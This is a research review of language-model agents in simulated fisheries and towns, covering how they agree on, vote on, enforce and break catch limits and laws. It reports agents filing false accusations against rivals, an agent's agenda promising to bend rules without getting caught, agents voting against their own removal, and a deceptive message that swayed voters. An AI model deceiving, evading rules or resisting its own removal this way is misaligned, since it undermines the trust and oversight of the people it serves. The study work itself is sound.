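It is hard to say how much of Luke's change was due to the agreement. Luke proposed having a limit but never agrees to 10 tons in the printed conversation, though it does in a conversation from another mixed group, where it promises to catch 10 tons if everyone else does the same. The mayor had also just announced that everyone else caught 10 tons, so Luke could have been copying its neighbors. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini can't be used to separate these explanations, because their five agents take 20 tons each in the first month and leave no fish for a second.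 A run in which Luke saw the others' catches but had no conversation would be a better comparison.

### Five missed targets

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which agents sharing a house had to remove trash before it accumulated, so cooperating meant taking out more. In one run, five DeepSeek-V3 agents had agreed to take out at least 15 units each. By their sixth conversation, the monthly report listed 7, 11, 10, 14 and 8 units.

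Every agent had missed the target. They all acknowledged this politely, and most then suggested lowering the target. The new plan was 12 units each, with agents taking turns to take out 5 extra, and Kate volunteered to go first. On its face, the same model that kept its fishing limit so well had a violation rate of 100% here, and the group responded by relaxing its rule.

But the five amounts add up to exactly 50. GovSim distributes a resource at random when agents request more than is left, and the trash version kept that setting. If only 50 units of trash were left and all five agents had requested 15, the report could look just like this, and the agents would have been apologizing for something the simulator did. The published conversation includes what each agent removed, not what it requested, so either reading is possible.

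### Could not, or would not?

A group can lose its lake because its agents want more than their share or because they don't understand how much is too much. To tell these apart, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four short tests outside the game, with 150 problems per test:

- predict next month's stock when everyone catches a given amount
- choose a catch alone, with no group to talk to
- calculate the largest sustainable catch, assuming everyone takes the same
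- calculate it without being given that assumption

Models that scored higher on each of the four tests tended to survive longer in the game. The correlation was strongest for the test of choosing a sustainable catch alone, which statistically accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. This is not very surprising, because the test is nearly the same as the first month of the game.

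In the fishery scenario, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, calculated the sustainable catch correctly in 9% of problems when it could assume equal shares, and it never chose a sustainable catch. It seems not to have understood the problem. Llama-3-70B got the same calculation right every time it was asked, yet chose a sustainable catch in only 4% of cases. That could be greed, or the model may not have considered the limit when deciding how much to fish.

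A reminder helped to separate these two explanations. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. They call this universalization, after the moral test of what would happen if everybody did the same. Average survival rose by about four months. With Haiku and Llama-3-70B, the fishery had collapsed in the first month of every run, but with the added sentence it survived in every run.

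The reminder contained no order and no penalty. An agent that understood the danger and wanted the fish anyway would have had no reason to change, so unwillingness can't be the main explanation for these collapses. But Llama-3-70B's pasture runs still ended in the first month even with the reminder.

Why the reminder worked is less clear. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026), a second replication, confirmed the improvement but traced most of it to the number in the reminder. Explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical prompts, so the agents may have been using the figure as a target, without thinking about what would happen if everybody overfished. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test a method of coordination, leaves the reminder out because it would supply reasoning that agents are meant to produce themselves. Survival with the reminder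 is also weak evidence about whether agents follow rules they adopted, because the experimenters provided the crucial number before the agents had talked.

The arithmetic also matters less for keeping a limit than for choosing one. An agent that has agreed to 10 tons only needs to know that 12 is more than 10, so Haiku could fail all four tests and still keep to the limit. The tests help explain why some groups collapse and why others, like Kate's, adopt limits that don't work, but they can't explain why an agent would break a limit it remembers.

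### Newer models

The 2024 conclusion that only the largest models can sustain the resource no longer holds. In the 2025 replication, DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for all twelve months and caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent. Silverio et al. found that recent small models could also succeed, in particular the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Llama-3-70B, which has five times as many parameters, had failed.

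Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested later models in a four-agent simulation closely related to GovSim. When all four agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B sustained the resource in all five runs. So did GPT-4o-mini, which empties the lake in the original GovSim in a month. The reasoning model o4-mini sustained the resource in only two of five runs, so newer models don't always show more restraint.

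Those agents faced much less temptation, however. No ordinary agent could take more than a quarter of a full pool, and the game also paid each one a share of whatever the group left behind. Taking one more unit earned an agent 1 point but immediately reduced its share of the remainder by three quarters of a point. In GovSim, an agent that takes an extra ton gains all of it and loses nothing that month. When Borah made one agent a "king" who chose last and could take everything that remained, GPT-5 groups failed in all five runs.

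Other changes to the game also produced failures with recent models. In one version of Rehm's fishery, runs lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 7.8 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Agents' restraint can also depend on how their relationships are described. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's rules but added statements about how agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in groups of three. Positive relations led to clearly better scores than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, on a measure that combines survival, overuse and other outcomes. This may be because an agent that distrusts its neighbors has less reason to believe they will keep an agreement.

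Telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with saying nothing about them. If a sentence that seems to add no information can change how well a group manages its lake, a fair comparison between agreed and imposed catch limits would have to keep every other word of the prompt the same.

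## Fisheries that vote on a norm or elect a leader

GovSim's agents have no official record of what they agreed, only their own notes. Two later studies added a vote before the harvest, so every agent reads the same winning text and then decides for itself how much to fish. The agents vote on a short norm in Gupta et al. (2025) and for a leader with an agenda in the AgentElect framework (Faulkner et al., 2026).

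Breaches of a rule with a fixed text should be easy to count, but neither study reports a count. Their other results still give some evidence of whether the vote changed how much agents fished, though for AgentElect that evidence is less favorable than the headline figures.

### One round in the voting village

In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, villagers share a lake that can hold 300 units of fish. Each villager has to eat a certain amount every day and dies if its payoff falls below zero. Unlike in GovSim, nobody tells the villagers how fishing translates into income, so they have to learn it by watching what happens.

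In each round, an agent answers four prompts:

1. It chooses its fishing effort, a number from 0 to 1.
2. Having seen everyone's effort and total payoff, it can name one villager to punish.
3. It rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community.
4. It votes for one of the proposed policies by copying out the exact text.

Every agent's prompt then includes the winning policy, below the agent's own strategy. The effort prompt includes an instruction to consider both but doesn't specify which takes priority. An agent can therefore go against the community's policy without disobeying its prompt.

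The exception is any agent whose starting strategy is "Follow the community guidelines strictly". Each agent's strategy is drawn from a list of eight altruistic or eight selfish sentences, and this is one of the altruistic ones. An agent with this strategy is also obeying the experimenters when it follows the group's rule.

A punished villager loses a fixed amount of payoff. According to the prompt, the punisher also loses some, but the published default parameters set that loss to zero.

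The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini. They varied how fast the fish regrew and whether the group started altruistic, selfish or mixed, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each combination.

### Did the catches follow the norm?

Many of the proposed norms named a level of effort. In the lake with fast regrowth, the published examples from DeepSeek-R1 groups call for an effort of 1.0 at the start, 0.6 by round 10 and between 0.6 and 0.65 at the end. GPT-4o's examples go from 1.0 to "0.9 or lower", then 0.8 and finally 0.6. (Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, which doesn't match their own examples.)

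The paper also reports that the norms matched how the groups fished. DeepSeek-R1 groups settled into a stable pattern by rounds 15 to 20 and later fished slightly more, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups settled at a lower level and stayed there.

We would expect this if agents followed their norms, but also if they proposed norms that matched what they were already doing. Villagers write their proposals just after seeing how much everyone fished, and many proposals start with the word "continue". GPT-4o's first example recommends continuing at full effort, a rule that nobody could break by overfishing.

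Better evidence comes from runs in which the researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with and without the vote, and with and without the chance to learn from more successful neighbors. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups with only the learning lasted 17.6, and groups with only the vote lasted 27.1. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both, assuming equal numbers of runs.

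A shared norm added about eleven rounds to a group's life, so it almost certainly affected how much agents fished. The benefit depended heavily on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, against 32.3 for the other two models. No version broadcast a norm written by the experimenters, so the comparison can't show whether it mattered that the villagers had chosen the norm themselves.

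Longer survival doesn't mean closer compliance either, because agents in this village could starve by fishing too little. In the lake with fast regrowth, this sometimes happened to groups of smaller models that started out altruistic, and selfish groups often outlived them.

Some norms were also impossible to follow. By round 40, one of DeepSeek-R1's examples required each villager to contribute a percentage of its payoff to a common pool. None of the four prompts gives an agent a way to transfer anything, so even a villager that wanted to comply would have broken this rule every round.

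### When agents judge compliance in words

The villagers' punishments don't reliably show who broke the community norm. The punishment prompt asks each agent whether others have violated "these standards", meaning both the community's policy and the agent's own strategy. An agent whose strategy is to "compete to harvest more than others" might therefore punish a neighbor that followed the norm. The reply contains only an ID number, so it doesn't show which standard the punisher applied.

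A numeric norm avoids much of this uncertainty. If the norm is "0.6 or lower" and an agent chooses 0.7, it has exceeded the limit by 0.1, and no interpretation is needed. Under a norm such as "reduce effort, allowing flexibility for those who need it", 0.7 could be a breach or a permitted exception. A judge that reads the norm can take the exception into account, which a simple threshold can't, but two judges may reach different verdicts.

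*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how reliably a language model can judge whether agents follow norms. In one of its three simulated environments, a fishery, agents must follow prose guidelines on sustainable fishing and honest reporting, adapted from a United Nations code. GPT-5-mini judged whether each agent had violated the guidelines, based on the agent's recent actions. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4 for 81–89% of agents across the environments, and it tended to miss violations. A difference of a few percentage points between two groups' violation rates could therefore easily come from the judge's errors.

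Agents that judge their competitors have an additional reason to judge them wrongly. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, agents told to win aggressively often filed false reports against others, even when their prompts didn't suggest doing so. Gupta and colleagues didn't tell their selfish villagers to abuse punishment, but the villagers were competing for the same fish as the neighbors they judged.

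Gupta and colleagues do have two numerical measures of norms, but both compare texts. They turn each agent's norm into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Individual similarity" is the average similarity between pairs of agents' norms. "Alignment" is the average similarity between an agent's norm and the group norm. In this calculation, though, the group norm is the average of the agents' own norms, not the text that won the vote. Alignment therefore contains no information beyond similarity, because for a group of N agents

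similarity = (N × alignment² − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

In a group of ten, an alignment of 0.9 always means a similarity of 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4 scored very high on both measures, yet in the lake with fast regrowth its groups typically lasted about 30 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1's often reached 50. Agents that write similar norms may still fish very differently from what those norms prescribe.

An agent may apologize for a breach and promise to change, then carry on as before. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues for this reason that researchers should measure norms by what agents do. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores actions with fixed formulas and messages with a language-model judge. In its common-pool game, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than Grok-4.1 on actions (91 to 89) but lower on communication (73 to 80). These scores measure general social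 skill, not compliance, but they show that judging agents by words instead of actions can reverse their ranking.

Catches that match the norm don't prove that agents are following it. If all ten villagers fish at 0.6, each may have independently decided that 0.6 is sensible. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes studies that treat converging behavior as proof of a norm and argues that researchers also need to make agents' expectations observable. In the voting village, researchers could ask each agent before the harvest how much it expects others to fish, then change the winning norm to 0.5 and check whether both the expectations and the catches change.

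### Electing a fisher with a personality

AgentElect returns to GovSim's 100-ton lake, with eight agents instead of five and six monthly cycles instead of twelve. The growth factor is no longer always 2, but a random number between 1 and 3 each month. At the average factor of 2, a full lake can sustain a catch of 6.25 tons per agent:

(100 × 2 − 100) ÷ (8 × 2) = 6.25

That is only a rough guide, because in a month with a factor of 1 the fish don't regrow and any catch shrinks the stock.

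Each candidate's prompt assigns it one of four personalities. Altruistic candidates sacrifice their own income for others, prosocial ones want everyone to do well, individualistic ones care only about themselves, and competitive ones also want to do better than their neighbors. Ordinary voters have no assigned personality. Faulkner and colleagues compared elected leaders with fixed leaders, who stay in charge without a vote, and with groups that had no leader. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told agents in some runs to be honest and in others that they could conceal and manipulate information. They ran each setting ten times and added a set of 20-agent groups using GPT-4.1, for a total of 640 runs.

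When one candidate of each type ran, voters mostly favored the prosocial and altruistic ones, who received 3 to 4 votes per cycle, while competitive candidates often got none.

Groups with elected leaders scored 55.4% higher on social welfare and survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader. They scored 16.7% higher and survived 35.5% longer than groups with fixed leaders. The welfare score appears to be the group's total catch, since groups that emptied the lake in the first cycle scored 100.

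The gains over leaderless groups look smaller in the detailed results. A plain average across the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction gives gains of 43% in welfare and 58% in survival time. The published survival figure may be higher because it gives more weight to the 20-agent groups. Without a leader, those groups never got past the first cycle, so almost any longer survival is a large percentage improvement.

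### What produced the gains

The results for GPT-4o in groups of eight told to be honest show why the average gains are a poor measure of compliance. Catches are in tons per cycle.

| Leadership | Welfare | Cycles survived | Prosocial candidate's catch | Competitive candidate's catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected, one candidate of each type | 179 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| Elected, two prosocial candidates and none competitive | 186 | 5.6 | 4.1 | – |
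| Elected, two individualists and no altruist | 171 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 4.9 | – |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | – | – |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | – | – |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | – | 34.7 |
| None | 118 | 1.9 | – | – |

The fixed-leader average includes groups with a competitive leader, and those groups destroyed the lake almost immediately. Without them, the average welfare under fixed leaders in this table rises from 167 to 189, above the elected average of 179. The same reversal happens in three of the eight combinations. Avoiding a terrible leader is a benefit of elections, perhaps the main one, but it comes from choosing the right agent and doesn't require anyone to follow that agent's plan.

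In seven of the eight combinations, groups with a fixed prosocial leader also scored higher than the average elected group, though only slightly in one. Candidates who lose an election keep fishing, so an elected prosocial leader may share the lake with a competitive rival, while a fixed prosocial leader doesn't. The higher scores therefore don't show that agents prefer to obey leaders they didn't choose.

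The prosocial candidates' catches stayed between 4.1 and 4.9 tons, whether or not the group held elections and whoever else was running. An agent told to care about everyone's outcome would probably fish modestly under any agenda, so its restraint is poor evidence that it is following the agenda.

Competitive candidates are more informative because they had a reason to break a limit. They read the same winning agenda as everyone else and still took about 11 tons per cycle, nearly twice the sustainable share. As fixed leaders, they took 35 tons. Someone else's agenda might have restrained them, but the difference could also reflect how many fish were available. Groups with fixed competitive leaders rarely got beyond the first cycle, when the lake was full, while the 11-ton average also covers later cycles with fewer fish.

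The mix of candidates could matter as much as whether there was an election. When GPT-4o agents were allowed to deceive, the lake survived in all ten runs with the more altruistic mix but in only one of ten with the more competitive mix, under identical election rules. The more altruistic mix didn't do better with every model. In GPT-4.1's honest 20-agent groups, the more competitive mix had a welfare score of 207, against 117 for the more altruistic one, and the lake survived in all ten runs instead of eight.

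Personalities can't explain everything, however, because the ordinary agents in those 20-agent groups must have fished far less under an elected leader than they would have without one. Without a leader, the groups caught all 100 tons in the first cycle, or 5 tons per agent. If the sixteen ordinary agents in an elected group had fished at that rate and the four candidates had caught nothing, the group would have taken 80 tons and left 20. The stock could then have regrown to 60 tons at most, and the next harvest would have emptied the lake. The elected groups instead lasted 5.6 cycles on average and caught about 1.4 tons per agent per cycle.

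That is the best evidence in AgentElect that agendas affect catches, but it does not show that agents kept to a quota. A group with an elected leader reads a plan before its first harvest, whereas leaderless groups fish before they have discussed anything, which is when most GovSim groups failed. Agents could be treating the agenda as a limit to obey, or only as a warning that overfishing will empty the lake.

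With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the welfare gain came from larger catches, not restraint. Honest groups without a leader already survived 5.9 of the 6 cycles, but had a welfare score of only 114. Groups with an elected leader survived about as long and scored 213, so they were catching nearly twice as much. The leaders may have persuaded overcautious agents to fish more, which is useful but unrelated to resisting the temptation to free-ride.

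### Looking for a quota to compare

A direct test would compare the limit in the winning agenda with each agent's next catch. The appendix to Faulkner and colleagues' paper includes agendas, catches and conversations, but it doesn't make this comparison, and its samples mostly come from different runs.

In one sample report, an altruistic leader lists the agents' catches as 4, 5, 7, 6, 8, 5, 6 and 5 tons. A separate sample of an altruistic agenda gives 5 tons each as an example of a fair quota. Half of the agents would have broken that quota, even though their average catch of 5.75 tons was below the sustainable share of 6.25. The appendix does not connect the two samples, so this comparison is only an illustration.

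The equality scores support the same conclusion. In the GPT-4o results above, elected groups scored 0.79 on an index where 1 means everyone caught the same amount, while groups with a fixed prosocial leader scored 0.97. Most of the sample agendas from altruistic and prosocial candidates promise equal shares. If those agendas won and everyone followed them, the elected groups' catches should have been nearly equal too.

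The agenda may not be the final rule. In one conversation, the elected altruist Julia proposes 4.1 tons each. Jack, an individualist who caught 20 tons the month before, asks for 6, and four others support this. Julia offers 5, then 5.5, and the conversation ends after Luke accepts. A catch of 5.3 tons the next month would exceed Julia's first proposal but not her last, so anyone counting violations would first have to decide which number the group adopted. The agents' memories could help, because in some runs they explicitly record the maximum catch the community agreed on.

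Selfish agendas pose a different problem. Competitive candidates' agendas openly reserve a large share of the catch for the leader, so a winner who then took 30 tons might be complying fully. One individualist promises to look for ways "to bend the rules in my favor without getting caught".

Many of the agendas also include penalties for overfishing, such as fines, smaller quotas or a temporary ban, but the simulation gives leaders no way to impose them. Faulkner and colleagues leave enforcement to future work. Some agents noticed the lack of enforcement. When the prosocial leader Kate asked Jack to explain a 10-ton catch, Jack replied that others were holding back, which left room for someone to take more. GovSim's overfishers usually avoided the subject, but Jack defended the catch and said it would keep happening "as long as the rules are loose". This attitude is unsurprising given Jack's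 assigned personality. The other agents mostly responded by calling for clearer quotas, and Julia wanted to rely on open communication instead of punishment.

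## Laws written as code that the simulation carries out

Jack could defend a 10-ton catch because nobody had the power to take the fish away. In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm gave agents that power. Five agents share a 100-ton lake with GovSim's growth rule. They write their laws as short Python programs, and the simulator runs every law the group passes. An agent that dislikes a law can do little once it is in force, so its best chance is to stop the law from passing.

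### From proposal to law

Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round. It saves anything it catches above that, and it starves and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings together fall below 7 tons. A run lasts twelve rounds unless the lake collapses first. Every round has the same steps:

1. Each agent chooses how much to fish.
2. The agents discuss what to do.
3. Each agent can propose one law, which may amend or repeal an existing one.
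4. The simulator tries out each proposal on a copy of the current lake and lists what would change. If the program breaks the rules of the game, for example by creating fish from nothing, its author gets two chances to fix it.
5. The agents vote, and a majority passes the law.
6. The law takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal it.

Voters read a one-sentence summary, which the same model writes, and the list of immediate effects from the trial run, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". They don't see the program itself. The list covers only what the law would do today. If a law removes members when the stock falls below 20 tons and the lake now holds 60, nobody appears on the list.

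### Where disobedience remains possible

Some laws move fish between agents' accounts and a shared treasury, and others remove a member from the fishery. The simulator carries out these laws directly, so agents cannot disobey them.

A catch cap leaves more room, because each agent still chooses its own catch. If an agent exceeds its cap, the simulator takes back some or all of the excess:

extra fish kept = (1 − penalty rate) × (catch − cap)

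The penalty rate starts at 1, so an agent with a cap of 10 tons can take 15 but keeps none of the extra 5. The agents can pass a law that lowers the rate, and at 0.4 the same agent would keep 3 of those 5 tons. Rehm doesn't report how often agents exceeded their caps. Even a low count would be weak evidence that they respected the law, because at the default rate an agent that cared only about its own catch would have no reason to exceed its cap.

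In the simulated fishery of *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a majority vote returns a sanctioned agent's catch to the shared pool. If the confiscated fish stayed out of the water instead, a breach could still damage the lake.

The simulator also limits how strict a cap can be. No law can reduce an agent's cap plus its savings below 7 tons, so five agents without savings can always legally take 35 tons between them. In a lake that can replace only 28 tons a round, the agents could obey the strictest possible caps and still deplete the stock.

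Some laws passed but had no effect. One group voted to add fish to poor members' accounts but forgot to deduct them from the treasury. The trial run didn't reveal the error because nobody was poor enough to qualify at the time. Whenever somebody did qualify, the simulator reversed the payment because it created fish from nothing, and no agent could have followed or broken the law.

### More survival, about as much overfishing

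Rehm tested eight models, one smaller and one larger from each of the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model played five runs with lawmaking and five without, for 40 runs per condition. A run counts as intact if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if members are removed by law.

| Fishery | Lake capacity (tons) | Sustainable catch | Five agents need | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
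|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant fishery, the number of intact runs rose from 21 without lawmaking to 30 with it. The p-value is .035, or .211 after correction for the six tests performed, so the improvement could well be chance. The uncorrected p-value implies that in 12 matched pairs only the run with laws was intact, and in 3 pairs only the run without them was. Those 3 pairs must all have come from Mistral Small 4, because every other model that had intact runs without laws was intact in all five of its runs with them.

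A general reduction in fishing can't explain the extra survival under laws in the abundant fishery, because average overshoot barely changed, from 20.8% to 19.8%. Rehm defines overshoot as the share of completed rounds in which the group's total catch exceeds half of the lake's capacity, which is the most a full lake can replace.

The average stayed flat because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Without laws, groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5 overshot in every round and emptied the lake after 2.6 rounds on average. With laws, they overshot in 46.7% of rounds and kept the lake intact in four of five runs. This is the clearest case of laws limiting overfishing. With other models, however, overshoot rose when laws were added, from 7.1% to 35.0% for Qwen 3.5 122B and from 23.3% to 49.7% for Mistral Small 4.

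More overshoot wasn't always harmful. With laws, every Qwen 3.5 122B run was intact, and the agents caught as much as the lake could sustainably provide. A total catch of 51 tons from a full lake counts the same as a catch of 100, so these groups probably exceeded the sustainable limit only slightly. Like GovSim's over-usage, overshoot also doesn't account for what the group's own rule allows.

Agents could also starve by fishing too little. Without laws, Mistral Large 3 never overshot in the abundant fishery, yet on average fewer than two of its five agents survived. Such a group needs larger catches or transfers to its poorest members. The agents could arrange both through laws, but none of Mistral Large 3's runs was intact with laws either.

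GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record with and without laws. In both conditions each agent caught an average of 7 tons a round, exactly what it needed to survive, so a cap at that level would have changed nothing.

Rehm didn't test a version in which agents write and vote on laws that never take effect, like the frozen constitution in *Project Sid*. Haiku's improvement could therefore come partly from drafting and debating laws, which gives agents another chance each round to think about the lake.

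The advantage disappeared when fish became scarce. In the strained fishery, all five agents could in principle survive by saving fish early on and using them to cover a later shortage of 2.5 tons a round. They did so in two of 40 runs, the same number as without laws. In the fatal fishery, the group had to share out its savings or shrink, and it stayed intact in only one run with laws.

### Voting down the law

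A selfish agent in GovSim can agree to a limit and then exceed it. In GovSim-SelfGovern, a selfish agent does better by voting no, which breaks no rule. Across the three fisheries, agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them.

| Kind of law | Proposed | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 1,012 | 358 | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 641 | 150 | 23.4% |
| Removal, ballot names the victim | 366 | 6 | 1.6% |
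| Removal, ballot names no victim | 98 | 7 | 7.1% |
| Other | 54 | 10 | 18.5% |

Agents rarely wrote removal laws against a particular neighbor. Of the 701 removal bills, including those from later experiments, 689 named nobody in the code and selected members by a general criterion, such as time in the fishery or position on a list. An agent could therefore discover from the trial run that its own bill would remove it from the group.

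Many agents voted against their own removal bills when the ballot named them. In the fatal fishery, agents running on models without extended reasoning supported their own removal bills 66% of the time when the ballot named only other agents and 19% when it named the proposer. One model approved its own bills 85% of the time when they would remove a peer and 3% when they would remove itself. A general dislike of removals can't easily explain that gap, since these agents had proposed them.

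Self-interest doesn't explain all of the blocking, though. When a removal bill in the fatal fishery named the agents it would remove, those agents voted for it 6% of the time, but the agents it would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time. Of these 118 bills, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, and a spared agent might reasonably have objected to such a drastic measure or worried about being next.

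Just one of those 91 bills passed, and it produced the fatal fishery's only intact run under ordinary voting. The bill removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. A comment in the code described the selection as a "fair lottery", but the program sorted members by how long they had been in the fishery. All five had been there from the start, so it kept the first agent on the list.

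Refusing to remove anyone could harm a group. All 7 runs whose first removal came in rounds 0 to 2 were intact, compared with 1 of the 6 whose first removal came in round 6 or later. The samples are small, and groups that act early may also be better run in other ways.

Rehm tested how much the vote itself was to blame by giving one agent the power to enact laws alone. Only 15% of those runs in the fatal fishery were intact. The dictators had no opposition but enacted few laws, about 3.3 per run, compared with 3.7 under majority rule. Two other changes helped more. Starting with 100 tons in the treasury raised the share of intact runs to 27.5%, as did letting agents reason at length before answering. With extended reasoning, 62% of proposals passed, including 12.9% of proposals to remove a named victim.

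### One law, 5,760 ballots

Live votes differ in too many ways to show why agents approve a removal, so Rehm also put a single fixed law to the vote thousands of times. Each vote was a separate prompt with no earlier rounds. An agent called Alex read that Casey had proposed permanently removing one member, either Blair or Alex. Rehm varied how scarce fish were and added different notes at the top of the prompt.

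Without a note, agents approved Blair's removal on 50% of ballots and their own on 15%. They accepted their own removal 4% of the time when the lake was plentiful and 34% of the time when it couldn't support everyone. In the second case, removing one agent would leave enough for the other four. Over twelve rounds, a 56-ton lake can yield at most 364 tons (28 in each of the first eleven rounds, then all 56 in the last), while five agents need 420 tons and four need 336.

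The notes had an even larger effect. Agents in the failing fishery accepted their own removal 91% of the time when given a note praising communal duty, and 2.5% of the time when given one telling them to put their own survival first. The communal note also endorsed removals and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so a cooperative attitude alone doesn't explain its effect. Still, a difference this large makes it doubtful that the agents have a stable interest of their own to defend. Their self-protection in the live votes may be a default that a paragraph of instructions can reverse.

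Another note allowed the group to remove a member only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. It provides a rare count of agents going against a rule. Casey's bill met none of these conditions, so a yes vote broke the rule. Agents still voted yes on 22.5% of the ballots about Blair, down from 50% without the note. The experimenters imposed this rule, but the votes show that agents can disregard a procedural rule in their prompt even where the simulator executes every law.

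### Consent to a law that names nobody

In another experiment, Rehm took a law that a group had passed during a run and varied the stock level that triggers it. When the stock falls to that level, the law removes any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7 tons. In one version, the trigger was just above the current stock, so the law would apply at once and the ballot named the agent it would remove. In the other, the trigger was 10 tons, well below the current stock, so the ballot listed no immediate effects.

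Agents approved the version with a named victim on 8% of individual ballots and the deferred version on 55%. A matching law that protected the same agent instead of removing it got 60% approval in the named version and 63% in the deferred version. Deferring the removal therefore eliminated most of the objection to it.

That comparison overstates the effect of hiding the victim's name, because the deferred law is also milder. It removes someone only if the lake nearly runs dry, which may never happen. By then, five agents who need 35 tons would already be in serious trouble. A follow-up experiment varied the timing and the naming separately.

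| Who would be removed | Now, unnamed | Now, named | Later, unnamed | Later, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A peer | 16.0% | 14.8% | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| The voter | 14.0% | 3.8% | 53.8% | 15.3% |

Delay alone made agents much more willing to approve a removal, whoever the victim was. When removal was delayed, adding one line telling voters that they would be removed cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3%, even though the law and its threshold were identical. Telling them that a peer would be removed made little difference.

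The agents had noticed the removal. In the original experiment, two thirds of their written reasons for votes on the deferred law mentioned it. When Rehm showed them the full code instead of the summary, 80% mentioned it, and approval was still far higher for the deferred version (35% against 4%). The ballot listed each agent's last catch, so voters could have worked out who was below the 7-ton line. Many apparently understood that the law would remove somebody but didn't connect this to their own position.

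Whether such a vote counts as consent is debatable. Ordinary laws also bind people before anyone knows whom they will affect, and that can make them fairer. But the figures on this ballot already pointed to one agent, so voting for the law was unlike agreeing to a lottery, where the loser has no good complaint about the result. The drop from 53.8% to 15.3% suggests that many yes votes depended on the voter not noticing this. That is a serious weakness in GovSim-SelfGovern, because a bound agent can't refuse to comply later and can only try to get the law repealed before it applies.

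In one live vote, a group running on Qwen 3.5 122B with extended reasoning unanimously passed a law in round 3 of the fatal fishery. In the trial run, the law set everyone's cap at 7 tons and listed all five agents as active. But the law also rechecked membership each round and removed anyone whose allowed catch and savings came to less than 7 tons. Two rounds later it removed four of the five agents who had voted for it. The group's run was intact by Rehm's definition.

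That outcome was unusual. Across all the experiments, 66 removal laws took effect after a trial run that named no victim (a dictator enacted 19 of these without a vote). Only 24 of the 66 were in runs that later removed a member. In ordinary live votes without extended reasoning, only 7.1% of such laws passed.

Human voters face a related problem in decentralized autonomous organizations, where members vote on a written description of a proposal before software on a blockchain runs the proposal's code. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 10,000 proposals that had taken effect and identified 69 with clear malicious intent and 475 that reflected irresponsible practice. Rehm's deferred ballots weren't deceptive in this way, since their summaries disclosed the removal.

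Deception also works on these voters. Rehm ran an automated search for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to approve a removal while fish were plentiful. The winning message, presented as an official correction, falsely claimed that the lake could no longer support everyone and that the agent facing removal had agreed to go and would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40.

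## Emergence World: fifteen days under a constitution agents could amend

Many of the laws that agents passed in the simulated town of Emergence World were ordinary text that nothing enforced, unlike the laws in Rehm's fishery. One research question in the project's online repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, is whether agents can "create, follow, and enforce their own laws without external authority". The published results cover how agents created laws in detail but include very little about whether they followed them.

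In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Four copies each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Everything else was the same, including the agents' roles, starting resources, tools and rules.

### Life and law in the town

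Agents have more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, publishing, voting, paying one another, punching, stealing and burning down buildings. Their energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by pitching its recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant.

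To change the constitution, an agent submits a proposal at the town hall. The proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so with ten agents alive, a proposal needs six more. A language-model agent called the Town Hall Administrator, which doesn't live in the town, then carries out the result. The Administrator can add an article, register a new tool, or create or remove an agent.

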